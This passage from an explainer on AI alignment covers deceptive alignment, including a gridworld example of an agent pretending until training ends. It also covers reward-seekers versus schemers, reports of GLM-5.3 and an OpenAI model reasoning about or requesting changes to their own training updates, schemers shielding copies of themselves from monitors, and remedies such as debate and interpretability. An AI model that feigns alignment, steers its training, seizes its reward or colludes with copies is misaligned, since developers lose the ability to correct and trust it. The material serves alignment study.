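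### Does the inner and outer split mislead?

Byrnes still considers the split a good starting point. An agent may get reward for doing the wrong thing, or it may do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Correcting the reward helps with the first problem but can't fix the second if the reward depends only on behaviour.

The split between outer and inner alignment becomes less useful when developers can also reward an agent for its reasons. Suppose they use a tool to read the agent's internal activity and lower its reward whenever it plans to deceive someone. The reward then depends partly on the agent's reasons, so failing to penalise a bad motive is partly an error in the reward. Byrnes thinks researchers should look for methods like this, which connect the designers' intentions directly to the agent's goals, instead of expecting to solve outer and inner alignment separately.

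Turner criticises the split more strongly, arguing that it turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Designers don't need a perfect reward that an agent then copies perfectly. As Carlsmith notes, a flawed reward can produce a good agent if the agent generalises to a goal that people want. For instance, the company that rewards revenue might end up with an agent that cares about long-run value instead, as its owners would want.

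Another objection, from a reader of Byrnes's work, is that "inner alignment" suggests there is a true reward for the agent to absorb, but training data don't determine what the reward should be in situations unlike any in training. The reader preferred to speak of errors in specifying the reward and to have no separate term for the rest of the problem.

The terms are still useful despite these criticisms. In the revenue scenario, more varied training helps if the company rewards value but does harm if it rewards revenue, so the company needs to know whether its reward is right.

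### Reward as an end or as a means

A model may seek reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else. The further aim could, in principle, be harmless. For example, Carlsmith imagines an AI that seeks high reward so that its designers will get pay rises. A more worrying case is a model that seeks reward to gain power or to keep training from changing its goals.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *deceptive alignment* for a model that acts as if it shares the training objective so that training won't change its real one. In their example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid for five episodes. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The designers can change that goal after either of the first two episodes, but not later.

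| Strategy | Episodes 1–2 | Episodes 3–5 | Times it reaches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, then A after the designers change its goal | A | 1 |
| Pretend to want A | A | B | 3 |

Pretending pays because there are three episodes after training. With only one, the agent would reach B once either way.

Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The model's goal must extend past the next training update, since otherwise the model has no reason to protect that goal. The model must know that training selects for some objective and have an idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, or it would have to pretend forever.

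Carlsmith's schemers include these models, as well as models that seek power for other AIs or don't mind if their own goals change. Not every model that deceives its developers is a schemer. For example, a model that wants reward for its own sake may fake good intentions if that earns it higher scores from graders.

Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that a model trained with standard methods would be a schemer, if it is capable, goal-directed and understands its situation. One reason to doubt that scheming would arise is that training may keep changing a schemer's goals no matter how well it performs. A schemer must also spend effort working out when to cooperate, which could lower its reward. Redwood Research adds that reasoning about when to stop cooperating might fade if the model never uses it in training. The model could then keep seeking reward or influence without remembering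 why.

The o3 experiments can't show whether the late checkpoint was a reward-seeker or a schemer. It did what it believed the grader wanted, as a reward-seeker would, but a schemer would do the same if it expected high reward to help it later. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by honestly offering the model reward for doing something harmful, since a schemer might refuse so that it doesn't expose itself.

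### Models that consider their own training

Deceptive alignment requires a model to think about how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally does this, which they call *update-aware reasoning*. They saw it in transcripts of standard tests whose tasks did not mention training or future models, and they had not tried to produce it.

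In some cases, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. In others, it considered what kind of agent to be in future. It took these considerations into account when deciding how to act.

A model that cared only about reward in the current episode would have no reason to think this way, because later updates can't affect that reward. But GLM-5.3 was not clearly scheming either. A deceptively aligned model does what training rewards in order to keep a goal its developers don't want. GLM-5.3 seemed to avoid bad behaviour in case training rewarded it, and it appeared to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting.

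It therefore does not fit neatly into any of Carlsmith's four classes. It resembles a schemer in how it reasons about training, but its goals seem closer to a saint's. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals, and a model could also be wrong about what its developers intend. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about graders and reward during reinforcement learning. If so, a model that starts by seeking reward can come to reason about much more than its current reward.

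OpenAI describes similar reasoning in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. In other cases, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward.

A model that asks for a negative reward is openly trying to influence its training. It is not trying to maximise its reward in that episode, at least if it expects someone to grant the request. The schemes above mostly classify models by their goals, so they would not distinguish a model that asks its developers to change an update from one that secretly adjusts its behaviour to control the update.

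### What the labels change in practice

A label is useful if it helps developers predict what a model will do and choose a remedy.

| Label | Likely behaviour in deployment | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint with a flawed reward | Keeps pursuing what developers mistakenly rewarded | Correct the reward |
| Model with a misgeneralised proxy | Pursues the proxy when it parts from the intended goal | Train on situations that separate the two |
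| Reward-seeker | Acts as if someone is scoring it, but takes control of the reward if it can | Remove predictable grading errors, protect the reward process and make honest offers |
| Influence-seeker | Behaves well while developers could replace it | Limit its access and look for evidence beyond its behaviour |
| Schemer | Cooperates until it sees a good chance to gain power | Secure and monitor it, and examine its internal activity |
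| Kludge or mixture | Depends on the situation | Test it in many kinds of situation |

Misdiagnosing a failure can lead to a fix that makes it worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a learned measure of how good each outcome is. A better world model should help if the agent fails because it predicts the world badly, but if its measure of good outcomes is wrong, a better world model will only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

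When developers don't know which goal a model has learned, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. For example, one mail model might forward invoices while another forwards PDFs, so a clerk would decide what to do with a job applicant's CV sent as a PDF. But a system that acts only when all its models agree may ask for help too often to be useful.

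Shah and colleagues suggest using other AI models to help expose a model that knows its behaviour is not what people want. In a debate, for example, two AIs each earn reward for pointing out flaws in what the other has done. Developers could also use interpretability tools to favour models that behave well for good reasons, though training might then produce a model that deceives the tools.

The difference between reward-seekers and schemers also affects whether developers can use a model to monitor copies of itself. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeker to report a copy's misconduct if it thinks accurate reports earn reward, since it gains nothing when the copy succeeds. A schemer might protect the copy because the two share a long-term goal. A reward-seeker becomes a less reliable monitor when misconduct is too subtle for people to recognise, because it may no longer expect a reward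 for reporting it.

Developers can classify a failure correctly and still respond to it in the wrong way. If they find a reward-seeker by making it an honest offer and then train it to refuse such offers, it may only learn to distrust them. Repeating this could leave developers with an influence-seeker or a schemer, which are much harder to detect. Redwood Research thinks competition makes this mistake more likely. A company whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models may have to choose between deploying one, training away the warning signs and falling behind its rivals.
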